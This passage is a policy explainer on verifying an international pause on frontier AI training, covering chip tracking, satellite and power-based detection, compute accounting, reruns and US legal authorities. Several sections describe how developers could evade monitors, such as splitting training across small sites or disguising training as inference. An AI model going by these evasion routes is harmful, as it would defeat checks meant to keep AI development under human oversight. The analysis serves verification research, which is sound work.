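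Future chips could report roughly where they are. A trusted server would send the chip a coded question and time the reply. A signal travels at most 300 kilometres per millisecond and has to go both ways, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Repeating the test from other servers could narrow the area. If thousands of chips stopped answering at once, officials would at least know to look for them.

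### What smuggling shows about leakage

Smuggling in violation of American export controls gives some idea of how many chips a tracking system might lose. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median would be about a third of China's total computing capacity. Indictments and investigative reports provide evidence for nearly 300,000, so the lower end of the range is fairly secure. A single cluster of 660,000 H100s could complete the 10^26 FLOP run in less than five days, though smuggled chips have probably gone to many different buyers.

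Individual smuggling cases can be large. Federal authorities arrested a California company owner, accusing him of helping to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. That sum would buy around 9,600 H100 chips at the 2025 price Scher and colleagues give, about $31,000 each.

On 8 December 2026 the Justice Department announced charges against three people in another case. Oreskovic (2026), in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*, notes that the indictment adds to earlier allegations about Super Micro computers. Prosecutors allege that the equipment passed US inspections after the valuable chips had left for China (*US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China*, The Korea Times, 2026). If they are right, a treaty body would have to identify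 individual chips and check them repeatedly, because counting them once would prove very little.

The United States has responded by widening its controls. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes prosecutions involving apparently legitimate companies and transit points in Southeast Asia. The Commerce Department has said it will require licences to ship advanced chips to five countries, with an exception for US-headquartered businesses.

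Trade records can point to smuggling that inspections miss. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The difference is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it, and Epoch AI didn't publish the comparison until September 2026. Such records may show that chips are missing without showing which building they went to.

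A treaty could improve on export controls by requiring every member to open its customs records and investigate discrepancies. China has no duty to help enforce American export rules.

### Matching chips to owners and buildings

A search for undeclared chips would probably start with sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that about 20.2 million frontier AI chips exist worldwide, of which it traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the total is in H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips is different.

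Chinese owners have about 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million chips, and others have 3.4 million. Epoch AI's *FAQ* names smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, businesses and research organisations as likely owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of these chips too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

That figure is very uncertain. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error that had added about a million H100-equivalents to the "other" owners, as much as the total Koopmanschap and Barten consider missing. The world's stock has also grown a lot since they took their figures. Epoch AI found that in the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of the TPU chips it makes for Google.

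Investigators who know a chip's owner may still not know where the chip is. Koopmanschap and Barten reported that Epoch AI had identified the facilities housing 15% of the world's frontier chips. By 3 December 2026 its catalogue covered an estimated 46% of AI computing capacity, with a range of 30% to 79%, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. The increase suggests that many of the missing sites were unstudied rather than secret.

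Coverage is much weaker in China. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported 86 sites in the catalogue in September, and Globaia's *The Build-out* counts only three of them as Chinese. Globaia attributes the low count to what researchers can verify from open sources, not to where companies are building. Epoch AI also acknowledges that the many data centers below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of AI compute.

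Employees and suppliers may know about a site that appears in no public record. Rahman suggests rewarding them for reporting unauthorised training runs, in the way the SEC rewards people who report securities fraud, with 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate has passed, would apply this approach to export violations.

### Cooling, power and the 10-megawatt limit

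Epoch AI searches satellite images for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory. Its analysts can also estimate a site's size from its cooling fans. At one Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document gave almost exactly the same capacity.

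Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. They rely mainly on a classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer, which recognised every data center above that size in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. A building with 10,000 H100s needs unusually large cooling equipment for its floor area. A building with 1,000 may have cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 may have no distinctive features visible from outside.

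This limit is approximate. The classifier missed only four facilities, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller ones. They also allow only about one kilowatt per H100. At the 1.5 kilowatts per chip used earlier, a site with 10,000 H100s would draw 15 megawatts and be slightly easier to find. Newer chips make the same computing capacity harder to find because they do more work with the same power. By Epoch AI's figures, xAI's Colossus 2 has 1.1 million H100-equivalents and draws 946 megawatts, so a 10-megawatt site with the same hardware would have the capacity of nearly 12,000 H100s.

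Electricity records offer a separate check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, few enough for investigators to examine individually. Investigators would have to rule out smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines, which also use large amounts of power around the clock. There are 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of other businesses use similar amounts of power. Investigators also need the utility's cooperation, which a hostile government could block.

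Satellite analysis and power records are more useful together. If each missed one large site in five, and their errors were independent, only one site in 25 would escape both. But both methods work less well when an owner is trying to hide a site. In that case, Koopmanschap and Barten say, nobody can rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although one at the upper end would be hard to conceal.

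### What a site at the limit could train

At the speed used in the earlier examples, 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second for each chip, a facility with 10,000 H100s could perform in a year (3.15 × 10^7 seconds)

10,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP

That is slightly more than the 10^26 threshold in California's law and the Senate bills, and about 126 times the level at which MIRI's draft agreement would prohibit training. The facility would reach the prohibited level in less than three days.

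| H100s at one site | FLOP in a year | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Satellite detection, if nobody hides the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 7 hours | Reliable |
| 10,000 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 2.9 days | Mostly reliable |
| 1,000 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 29 days | Unreliable |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 9.5 months | Very unlikely |
| 16 | 2.0 × 10^23 | 5 years | Very unlikely |

The satellite limit is 625 times MIRI's registration threshold of 16 H100s. The threshold makes sense as a legal rule, but inspectors couldn't enforce it with satellites. A site with 100 H100s would have to register and could complete a prohibited run within a year, yet it would probably look like an ordinary building. Scher and colleagues therefore combine physical detection with sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence work, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections.

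### Training spread over many small sites

A developer might also divide a training run among many sites, each small enough to stay below the registration threshold. In ordinary training, chips exchange information constantly over very fast connections, so companies put them in the same place. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for a while before sharing compressed updates with the others. This greatly reduces communication between sites, so ordinary internet connections may be fast enough.

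MIRI's draft already forbids this, because it treats chips that work together on a task as one cluster. The rule would be hard to enforce, though, because inspectors who found one small site might not be able to prove that it belonged to a larger network.

Rahman, who works at MIRI, built a simulator to test how serious the problem is. Its results suggest that a developer with up to two years could exceed 10^24 FLOP with less than $2 million of hardware spread across unregistered sites. Exceeding 10^25 FLOP would take about $31 million, and 10^26 about $3.8 billion. The largest run would produce a model only about as good as one a conventional data center could train with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

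These results depend on a long extrapolation. The largest published run using this kind of method, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and Rahman estimated the main efficiency losses from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model. Rahman considers the general finding robust but the exact figures very uncertain above 10^26 FLOP. The simulator also assumes the developer has enough high-quality data to avoid repeating it. But research on these methods continues at Google and elsewhere, so performance could improve.

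In response, MIRI changed its definition of a cluster. The original definition counted only computing speed, but a site's memory also limits the size of the model it can work on. Under the new definition, owners must register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) estimates that the change would force a violator to use five times as many sites and would nearly double the violator's costs. Rahman's paper, published a month later, puts the added cost at roughly 50% for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP.

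Rahman also rated other ways to catch such a network:

| Measure | Against private groups | Against governments | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit on unregistered sites | Medium | Medium | Low |
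| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |

Rahman recommends the last four. Inspections could be especially productive because evidence at one site might lead investigators to the rest. The United States and Russia set a precedent by inspecting each other's nuclear facilities at short notice. But none of the measures rates higher than "medium" against a government, the violator most likely to have billions of dollars and secure buildings.

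Some critics think any control on chips will eventually fail because of this problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes an argument that AI computing is just distributed computing, so governments could restrict it only by controlling computer networks everywhere. According to the paper, inspectors could lose the ability to physically detect frontier runs within a decade if training keeps spreading out.

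### How much an inspector has to find

Supporters of a pause reply that inspectors don't have to find every chip, only make violations slow, expensive and likely to be discovered. Rahman makes this argument for the memory limit, which would not stop a determined developer but would force it to use more buildings, make more purchases and hire more staff. Each of these would give investigators another chance to discover the network.

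Suppose a network needs 200 technicians, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%

With only ten staff at a single site, the chance of at least one report would be about 10%. In Gan's model, a 32% chance of detection within the response window was enough to deter cheating, so a large private network would be a bad risk. Staff in a secret government programme might be much less willing to talk. If each had a 0.1% chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report from a large network would fall to 18%.

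The cost of hardware is a good safeguard against the largest training runs. A private company would find it very hard to spend $3.8 billion on AI hardware without attracting the attention of banks, suppliers or tax officials. It could much more easily spend $2 million unnoticed, which in Rahman's simulation is enough to exceed MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP. How much such a breach matters depends on what a model trained with that much compute can do.

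Barnett argues that governments should judge a tracking system by the number of chips it misses, not by the percentage it finds. If inspectors found 99% of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents in Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, they would still miss about 200,000, twice as many as the example run uses. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so missing 1% will mean missing more chips every year.

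Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, so Barnett wants governments to start tracking chips now, even if they never impose a pause. Barnett would also limit small buyers' direct purchases and encourage them to rent from large cloud companies instead. That would keep more chips where inspectors can find them, but it would make universities and small firms more dependent on a few providers, some of which develop competing models.

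## Checking what declared chips and researchers are doing

A company can break a pause with chips that inspectors have already found. Most proposals for a pause would let existing models keep serving users, so inspectors can't just cut the power to those chips. They have to distinguish inference, which the agreement permits, from training, which it limits.

Suppose the owner of the 100,000-chip cluster declares that it now runs only finished models, under an agreement that adopts MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP per training run. At 40% utilisation, a run of that size takes about 694,000 chip-hours (one chip working for one hour). The cluster supplies 72 million chip-hours in 30 days, so the owner could break the agreement with less than 1% of a month's computing, or 0.08% of a year's.

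*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes compute accounting, in which a chip owner tries to show that the chip-hours it can't explain are too few for a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits this into the claim that the declared work is what the owner says it is and the claim that the chips did nothing else.

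### Declaration, chip count and seals

The owner first gives inspectors a list of its chips and starts a log. Each entry identifies a job, the model and code involved, the chips that ran it and when. The log commits the owner to specific claims that inspectors can test later, but it is not proof by itself.

Inspectors then count the chips and check their serial numbers. They can point cameras at the server racks and help guard the entrances, as American and Soviet inspectors did outside each other's missile factories from 1988. These measures show that the declared chips are in the building and stay there. A single visit can't show that they stay, as the alleged smuggling through Megaspeed illustrates. Cameras and guards don't reveal what the chips are computing.

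Seals show whether somebody has opened a server. A more ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), puts each AI chip in a tamper-proof box with a secure processor. This processor could compare the chip's memory with the log, or stop the chip from exchanging data with unapproved chips. The box could destroy the chip if anyone forced it open. But each government would have to believe that the other hadn't hidden a back door in the processor, and no single technique can rule this out against a highly capable adversary.

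Inspectors can also make training harder without examining the chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data center into pods of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones outside. The slow connections could carry a chatbot's text but not the much larger updates that chips exchange when they train a model together. Existing network equipment could do this with minor changes, though the limit might also prevent the pods from serving images or video. A violator could still train a model slowly within one pod, since 128 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in a little over seven months. Training methods that need less communication would weaken the limit further.

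### Recording the traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway on every cable between a data center and the outside world. The gateway computes hashes of the traffic, which are short codes that don't reveal the data but would change if anyone altered it. Inspectors keep the hashes and the owner keeps the data. If inspectors later ask for a particular day's traffic, the owner can't substitute an altered version, because its hashes wouldn't match. Optical splitters give each side a copy of the signals from the other's equipment, so neither has to trust a processor that the other controls.

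The gateway makes it harder to send the results of secret training out of the building without leaving a record, but it doesn't prevent the training itself. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that an owner could still hide some information in a model's ordinary answers, and that the design fails if the building has any other link to the outside. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months, but they have not yet tested the complete system.

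### Reading the power supply

A power sensor outside the chips doesn't depend on the owner's software, so the owner can't falsify its readings by changing that software. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* said that power readings alone couldn't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Five months later, in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) made that distinction on a single chip.

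Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and took 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their software separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. Training stood out mainly because the chip regularly stops to update the model's parameters, which changes the current in a recognisable way. When they disguised training as inference, an improved detector still caught at least 98% of it. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

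*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reverses the method by recording only permitted work and flagging anything that looks different. On one H200 running a small model, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary inference, usually within a few seconds. However, inspectors have to make the reference recording on the owner's own chips. If the owner managed to run training during the recording, the monitor could later miss hidden training without any sign of failure. Leaving a permitted activity out of the recording is easier to notice, because in Kimpson's test the alarm then stayed on almost constantly during that activity.

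Kimpson's monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, though one alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate. Inspectors could look for hundreds of chips that change their behaviour together, but this method would need testing on a large cluster.

A few meters on the building's power supply would be much cheaper than 100,000 probes. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for a regular pattern in the building's total power use. Chips that train a model together alternate between intensive computing and exchanging results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a 1% false-alarm rate. Against the most effective disguise, it detected at least 87% of runs over a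 full day, and the disguise required roughly two to four times as much compute.

These results come from simulations in which the main training run accounted for 90% of the computing load. A violator using 1,000 of the cluster's 100,000 chips would account for about 1% of it, and the rhythm of those chips would probably be undetectable among the rest. Inspectors would therefore need meters on much smaller groups of servers.

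Even a precise power meter can't count operations, because some use far more energy than others. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power readings alone only loosely bound how much undeclared computing could have taken place, but that rerunning declared work, with other restrictions, could reduce the uncertainty to about 6% of a machine's capacity. In a month, 6% of this cluster's capacity would be enough for at least six runs at MIRI's limit. Reinforcement learning also makes training more like inference, since the model spends much of its time generating attempts.

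### Rerunning a sample of the log

The log becomes much better evidence if inspectors can have some of the jobs rerun. They choose entries at random after the owner has submitted the log. The owner supplies the code, data and model for those entries, and a data center that both sides trust runs the jobs again. If the outputs match, the jobs probably happened as described. For a permitted training job, the trusted data center can resume from one saved checkpoint and check whether the result matches the next.

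If a fraction f of the logged jobs is false and inspectors rerun n of them, the probability of finding at least one false job is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the entries in a log are false, 300 reruns have a 95% chance of catching at least one false entry. If only 0.1% are false, the chance falls to 26%, and inspectors need about 3,200 reruns to raise it to 96%. The number of reruns needed depends on the share of false entries and hardly at all on the length of the log.

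Suppose each entry covers one chip for one hour, and the owner logs a prohibited run as ordinary inference. If the owner finished the run within 30 days, about 1% of the month's entries would be false, and rerunning 300 entries would probably expose it. If the owner spread the run over a year, 0.08% of the entries would be false, and 3,200 reruns would have a 92% chance of exposing it. At $2 per chip per hour, 3,200 reruns would cost $6,400. Large models run on several chips at once, which would multiply the cost, but checking would still cost little compared with building a data center that two rival governments both trust.

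The formula assumes that rerunning a false entry always exposes it. But chips can round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, so an honest job may not match exactly. If inspectors accept small differences, some false entries may pass. If reruns caught only half of the false entries, inspectors would need twice as many reruns. Engineers are reducing this problem. Cankaya and colleagues report that inference is already exactly reproducible on many systems if the hardware, software and grouping of requests stay the same, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek has published software for doing this in a frontier model.

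The calculation also covers only logged work. An owner that trained a model without logging it could pass every rerun. Inspectors have to look for such work by comparing the log with other evidence, such as power readings that show chips were busy while the log lists them as idle.

### Inspection at short notice

If the evidence conflicts, inspectors can demand to enter the data center at short notice, so that the owner has little time to prepare. There is a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members can request a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) points out that no country has ever used this power.

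A surprise visit can establish which chips are present, how cables connect them and which programs are running that day. It gives weaker evidence about what ran last month, because an owner can erase a computer's memory quickly, whereas many chemicals leave residues. Inspectors who already hold hashes of earlier traffic can at least tell whether the owner has altered or lost the records it promised to keep. Refusing them entry would give other countries grounds for suspicion but wouldn't prove that anyone had trained a model.

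### Which methods work now

The main reports agree that inspectors could begin with people and physical access, while most of the technology needs more work. The time estimates in the table come from Scher and Thiergart, and the obstacles from both their report and that of Baker and colleagues.

| Method | Time until ready | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Available now | Staff may be loyal to the violator |
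| Counting chips | Under a year | Inspectors must enter the building |
| Joint monitoring of entrances | Under two years | Needs a continuous presence |
| Tamper-evident seals | One to five years | Reveal tampering but don't prevent it |
| Secure processor beside each chip | Under two years for one version | Both sides must trust the processor |
| Security features built into chips | Three to five years | Owners may have to replace existing chips |
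| Network taps and power sensors | In development | A capable state might get around them |
| Rerunning declared work | In development | Needs a mutually trusted data center |

Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that governments can't yet verify rules about data-center computing but could after about five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about an agreement that governments need soon. The two reports differ more about how much access governments will allow than about the engineering. Scher and Thiergart think greater access can often replace missing technology, because an inspector who may walk through the building and read the code needs fewer special devices. But Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that an agreement might cover military and intelligence uses of AI, for which governments would be least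 willing to grant that access.

Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the chip-based methods, network taps and sensors until researchers solve a long list of problems. They also designed their system for projects that use thousands of chips over several months. A violator could reach MIRI's limit with 1,000 H100s in 29 days, so a treaty with that limit would need finer monitoring than they propose.

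Small pilot projects have begun. Amodo is building a system that combines network taps with rerunning on one rack of H200s. Lucid Computing, a start-up, operates H100 servers on which a government-funded red team tries to defeat verification methods. The red team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes, which makes its results more useful than a company's own demonstration. Neither project can yet show whether a method would work across 100,000 chips.

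In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), Chinese, American and other researchers discuss how the US and China could turn broad safety goals into specific claims that each can check. They want both countries to develop verification methods in ways that each can trust, but caution that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing.

### Secrets that inspectors might learn

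A government may reject even a reliable monitoring method because of what it would expose. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that two countries may both prefer an agreement to an arms race but be unable to find an acceptable level of monitoring, because enough monitoring to prevent cheating might also show one country how to attack the other. They found evidence of this problem in three settings, including Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War.

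Inspectors at an AI data center might learn where to aim a missile, how to break into the network or how a rival's best algorithms work. Revealing the algorithms could be particularly damaging because it would help a lagging competitor catch up. Scher and Thiergart think model weights and designs could become as sensitive as the locations of nuclear weapons.

Privacy-preserving checks are meant to reveal the answer to one question and nothing else. When the trusted data center reruns a job, it could report only whether the result matched. Even 3,200 such reports contain at most 400 bytes of information, far too little to reconstruct a model. American, Russian and international scientists worked on a similar idea for nuclear warheads in the 1990s, developing equipment that measured radiation behind an "information barrier" and showed inspectors only whether the warhead had passed.

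Each side also needs to know that the other hasn't influenced which jobs are in the sample. Cankaya and colleagues use a "coin-flip protocol" to produce random numbers for their gateway. Each side commits to a secret number before seeing the other's, and a device combines the two. Governments could use the same method to choose which jobs to rerun.

The trusted data center is harder to arrange. It would handle code and models that inspectors are not allowed to see, so spies from both countries would have strong reasons to attack it. Harack and colleagues consider putting it in a neutral location, where both sides could check the hardware. Inspectors would also learn very little from a "no match" result about what had gone wrong. They would need more access to find out whether they had discovered a secret training run or a software fault, and an owner hiding a secret run would be the most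 reluctant to grant it.

### Research that fits on one server

A data center could pass all these checks and still contribute to more powerful AI. Its owner could ask a permitted model to invent better training methods, which would reduce the compute a secret project needed. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues therefore restricts some research as well as large training runs.

Small experiments leave little for inspectors to find. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with the capacity of fewer than eight H100s, or roughly 10^21 FLOP. One eight-chip server could perform that many operations in less than four days, and would fall below even MIRI's registration threshold of 16 chips.

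However, many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large model, and some of the most important ideas improve large models much more than small ones. A secret research group would therefore eventually want a bigger cluster. Scher proposes reviewing the code of training jobs on monitored clusters for new methods. The group would then risk exposure by using those clusters, although it could still use hidden chips.

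Scher lists 28 mechanisms for checking restrictions on research. Eight concern covert projects, 12 apply to organisations that could easily break the rules (such as today's AI developers), five check declared chips and three aim to stop dangerous models, algorithms and data from spreading. Scher deliberately leaves open which research governments should ban. The list also includes five measures that aren't verification in the usual sense, such as having world leaders publicly tell their staff not to take part in secret projects.

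Scher considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the best ways to find covert projects. For declared organisations, the paper favours automated review of code and of what people ask AI models to do. Software could report possible violations without showing inspectors the rest of a company's work, but both sides would have to trust the software and know that it was examining everything.

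Criminalizing the research might achieve more than any inspection. Scher estimates, very speculatively, that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, because most people and investors obey the law. Suppose algorithmic efficiency now improves sixfold a year and its growth rate falls in proportion to effort. At 10% of the effort, efficiency would improve by about 20% a year, and the compute needed for a given ability would take about 26 years to fall a hundredfold, instead of less than three. Even an imperfect ban could therefore keep a compute threshold useful for much longer.

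### Intrusiveness and academic freedom

Some of the 28 mechanisms would barely affect researchers. A company could ask five employees from different departments to sign a statement that they know of no banned work. This would cost almost nothing, but Scher expects it to fail against a skilled violator. The more intrusive options include monitoring software on work computers, secure offices where staff can't bring their phones, sting operations and lie detectors.

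Scher acknowledges that scientists haven't established polygraphs as reliable screening tools, but thinks even weak signals could prompt further investigation. But when few people are breaking the rules, even a fairly accurate test can flag mostly innocent people. If ten out of 10,000 researchers were breaking the rules and a test correctly judged 90% of both the guilty and the innocent, it would flag nine violators and 999 innocent researchers, and investigators would have to treat all of them as possible suspects.

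Scholars might also have to register their plans and submit papers for approval before publication. Universities already review experiments on people in advance, but to protect the participants. A review of AI research would judge whether an idea was too useful, which is hard to predict. It would also change a field where people often publish code as they write it, and it could block some safety work. For example, researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make models follow people's intentions, but it also helped turn language models into successful products.

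The US government met a similar problem in 2014, when it paused funding for some experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It soon exempted several projects, including work on mice that scientists needed to study MERS. The pause affected a small number of projects the government was already funding. A ban on AI research would have to reach private companies and anyone with a suitable server, and in the United States it would also face constitutional limits.

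Scher warns that governments could misuse these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate science. The danger is much smaller if inspectors review training code only on large clusters. Few academics use such clusters, and the review would catch new methods when they start to matter most. Policing every small experiment would require far more surveillance and would probably still miss many of them. An agreement limited to large clusters would have to accept some continued progress in algorithms and lower its compute thresholds to compensate.

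### When AI does the research

If AI research is automated, inspectors will have to watch models as well as researchers. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people at most can contribute meaningfully to frontier research today. A secret project has to recruit some of them, and any of them might reveal it. A project that uses AI models to do the research needs fewer people, so it has fewer potential whistleblowers. Its operators can copy a model many times, and small models can run on consumer hardware that no registry covers.

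Automated research is in one way easier to police than human research, because reading everything a model writes raises fewer legal and moral objections than reading a scientist's messages. AI companies already use classifiers (software that sorts text into categories) to detect requests for help with weapons, and they could use them to detect banned AI research too. But users might disguise their requests, and the classifiers would help only on chips where inspectors knew they were running.

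A stricter rule would let chips run only models from an approved list. Inspectors would need evidence that each listed model couldn't do restricted research, but testers can't yet establish an upper limit on a model's abilities. The controls enforcing the list would resemble the digital locks that film and music companies use, which have a poor record of preventing copying.

Governments could also try to prevent the development of models that can do AI research. Scher suggests limiting computer code to 5% of a model's training data and setting a maximum score on tests of research ability. These limits come too late for today's best models, which already speed up research at the companies that built them. An agreement would have to keep their weights from being stolen, and Scher doubts that company security could withstand a well-resourced government. A secret project with the stolen weights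 of a sufficiently capable model would need only enough chips to run it.

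## Who could order a training run to stop, and whether the order would hold

If an inspector found a forbidden training run in Texas or California, someone would still need the legal power to stop it. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) asked whether officials could track and license frontier AI under existing federal law, and their short answer was "no". However, several old laws let officials demand information or restrict trade, and the Defense Production Act might be interpreted broadly enough to let them order a halt.

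### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950 to steer industry towards the needs of the Korean War. It originally let the president requisition property, but that power lapsed in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, so the president can't use the act to seize a data center. Three parts remain. Title I lets the government direct what companies do, Title III lets it pay them to expand production, and Title VII covers information and voluntary agreements.

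President Biden's 2023 order on reporting training runs relied on Title VII of the Defense Production Act (DPA), which allows the government to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Bullock and colleagues thought the published objections to that order were weak, although the Commerce Department had mostly used the power for one-off industry surveys. A president could revive the order and learn about a run before it began, but Title VII gives no power to stop it. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) doubt that the DPA even lets officials make a developer hand over a model for testing.

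Under Title I, the government can put its own contracts ahead of everyone else's. It could order a cloud company to give it the 100,000 H100s in the earlier example, and the developer's run would have to wait. But the government would need a defence use for the chips and would have to pay about $4.8 million a day for them, and the developer could look for other chips in the meantime.

Title I also allows the president to "allocate materials, services, and facilities" to promote national defense, a term that now covers homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Bullock and colleagues suggest that the government could allocate chips only to developers that met its safety requirements, or order the others to prioritize different work over frontier training. They call this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the act.

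In October 1942 the War Production Board, using similar powers under an earlier law, closed gold mines it considered nonessential so that workers and equipment could go to mines producing metals for the war. The order lasted until 1945. Leaving AI chips idle would not free anything for the military, so a president who cited this precedent would have to argue that preventing a dangerous model is itself national defense.

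Judges might reject that argument. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, points out that presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. Under the "major questions" doctrine, courts are also sceptical when the executive finds vast powers in ambiguous wording. Rozenshtein was writing about nearly the opposite demand, after Defense Secretary Hegseth threatened in February 2026 to use the DPA to make Anthropic supply its technology without its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Because refusing a DPA order is a crime, Rozenshtein thought a company would probably obey under protest and immediately ask a judge to suspend the order.

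Title III of the Defense Production Act is used to expand production, so it would not help the government stop a training run. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) describes a typical use, in which up to $150 million goes to expanding petroleum production, storage and logistics.

Most DPA powers are also temporary, and they lapsed for several weeks in late 2025. A stopgap funding bill drafted by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) moved their expiry to 11 December 2026 and became law in September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. A House bill would renew the act for five years but add conditions for using Title I, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. The bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would limit control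 over the general distribution of any material in the civilian market to one year, with a possible 180-day extension. Under that limit, a pause that relied on rationing chips could last about 18 months.

Section 708 of the act may be more useful. It gives companies a defence against antitrust suits when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the president has approved, and the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* lists it among the exceptions to the act's expiry date. Bullock and colleagues suggest that developers could use such an agreement to pause together or set a common pace for larger training runs, though it couldn't bind a company that declined to join.

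### Emergency powers, export controls and contracts

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets a president who has declared a national emergency block transactions involving a foreign country or national. The emergency must arise wholly or substantially from abroad. Officials could use IEEPA to stop a foreign developer from renting American chips, and the Biden administration relied on it when it proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. But when an American company trains a model on its own chips for its own use, there is usually no foreign transaction to block. IEEPA also exempts "informational materials", which might include model weights. The Supreme Court has struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs, which rested on the same act.

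Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934, an older emergency law, is even less suited to the purpose. It lets the president shut down certain devices that emit radio waves and could help someone navigate from more than five miles away. Bullock and colleagues think this could technically cover many computers, though perhaps not servers that communicate through optical fibre. They think a president is unlikely to use it against AI.

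Export controls work faster because the Commerce Department can send a company a letter that immediately requires a licence for a particular export, as it did to Nvidia in August 2022. Showing controlled software to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export, which is how the government could restrict Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. If officials applied the same rule to a model in training, the developer might have to take engineers who were neither citizens nor permanent residents off the run. That could badly disrupt the run, but a developer with enough other staff could lawfully continue.

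The government can also attach conditions to its contracts. Bullock and colleagues think courts would probably accept safety requirements for AI contractors, and perhaps even a rule barring contractors from doing business with companies that ignored those requirements. A developer could avoid the requirements by giving up government work, but under the second rule it might lose other customers too.

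| Power | Could it halt a domestic run? | What it does more easily |
|---|---|---|
| DPA Title I | Possibly, on an untested reading | Puts government orders first |
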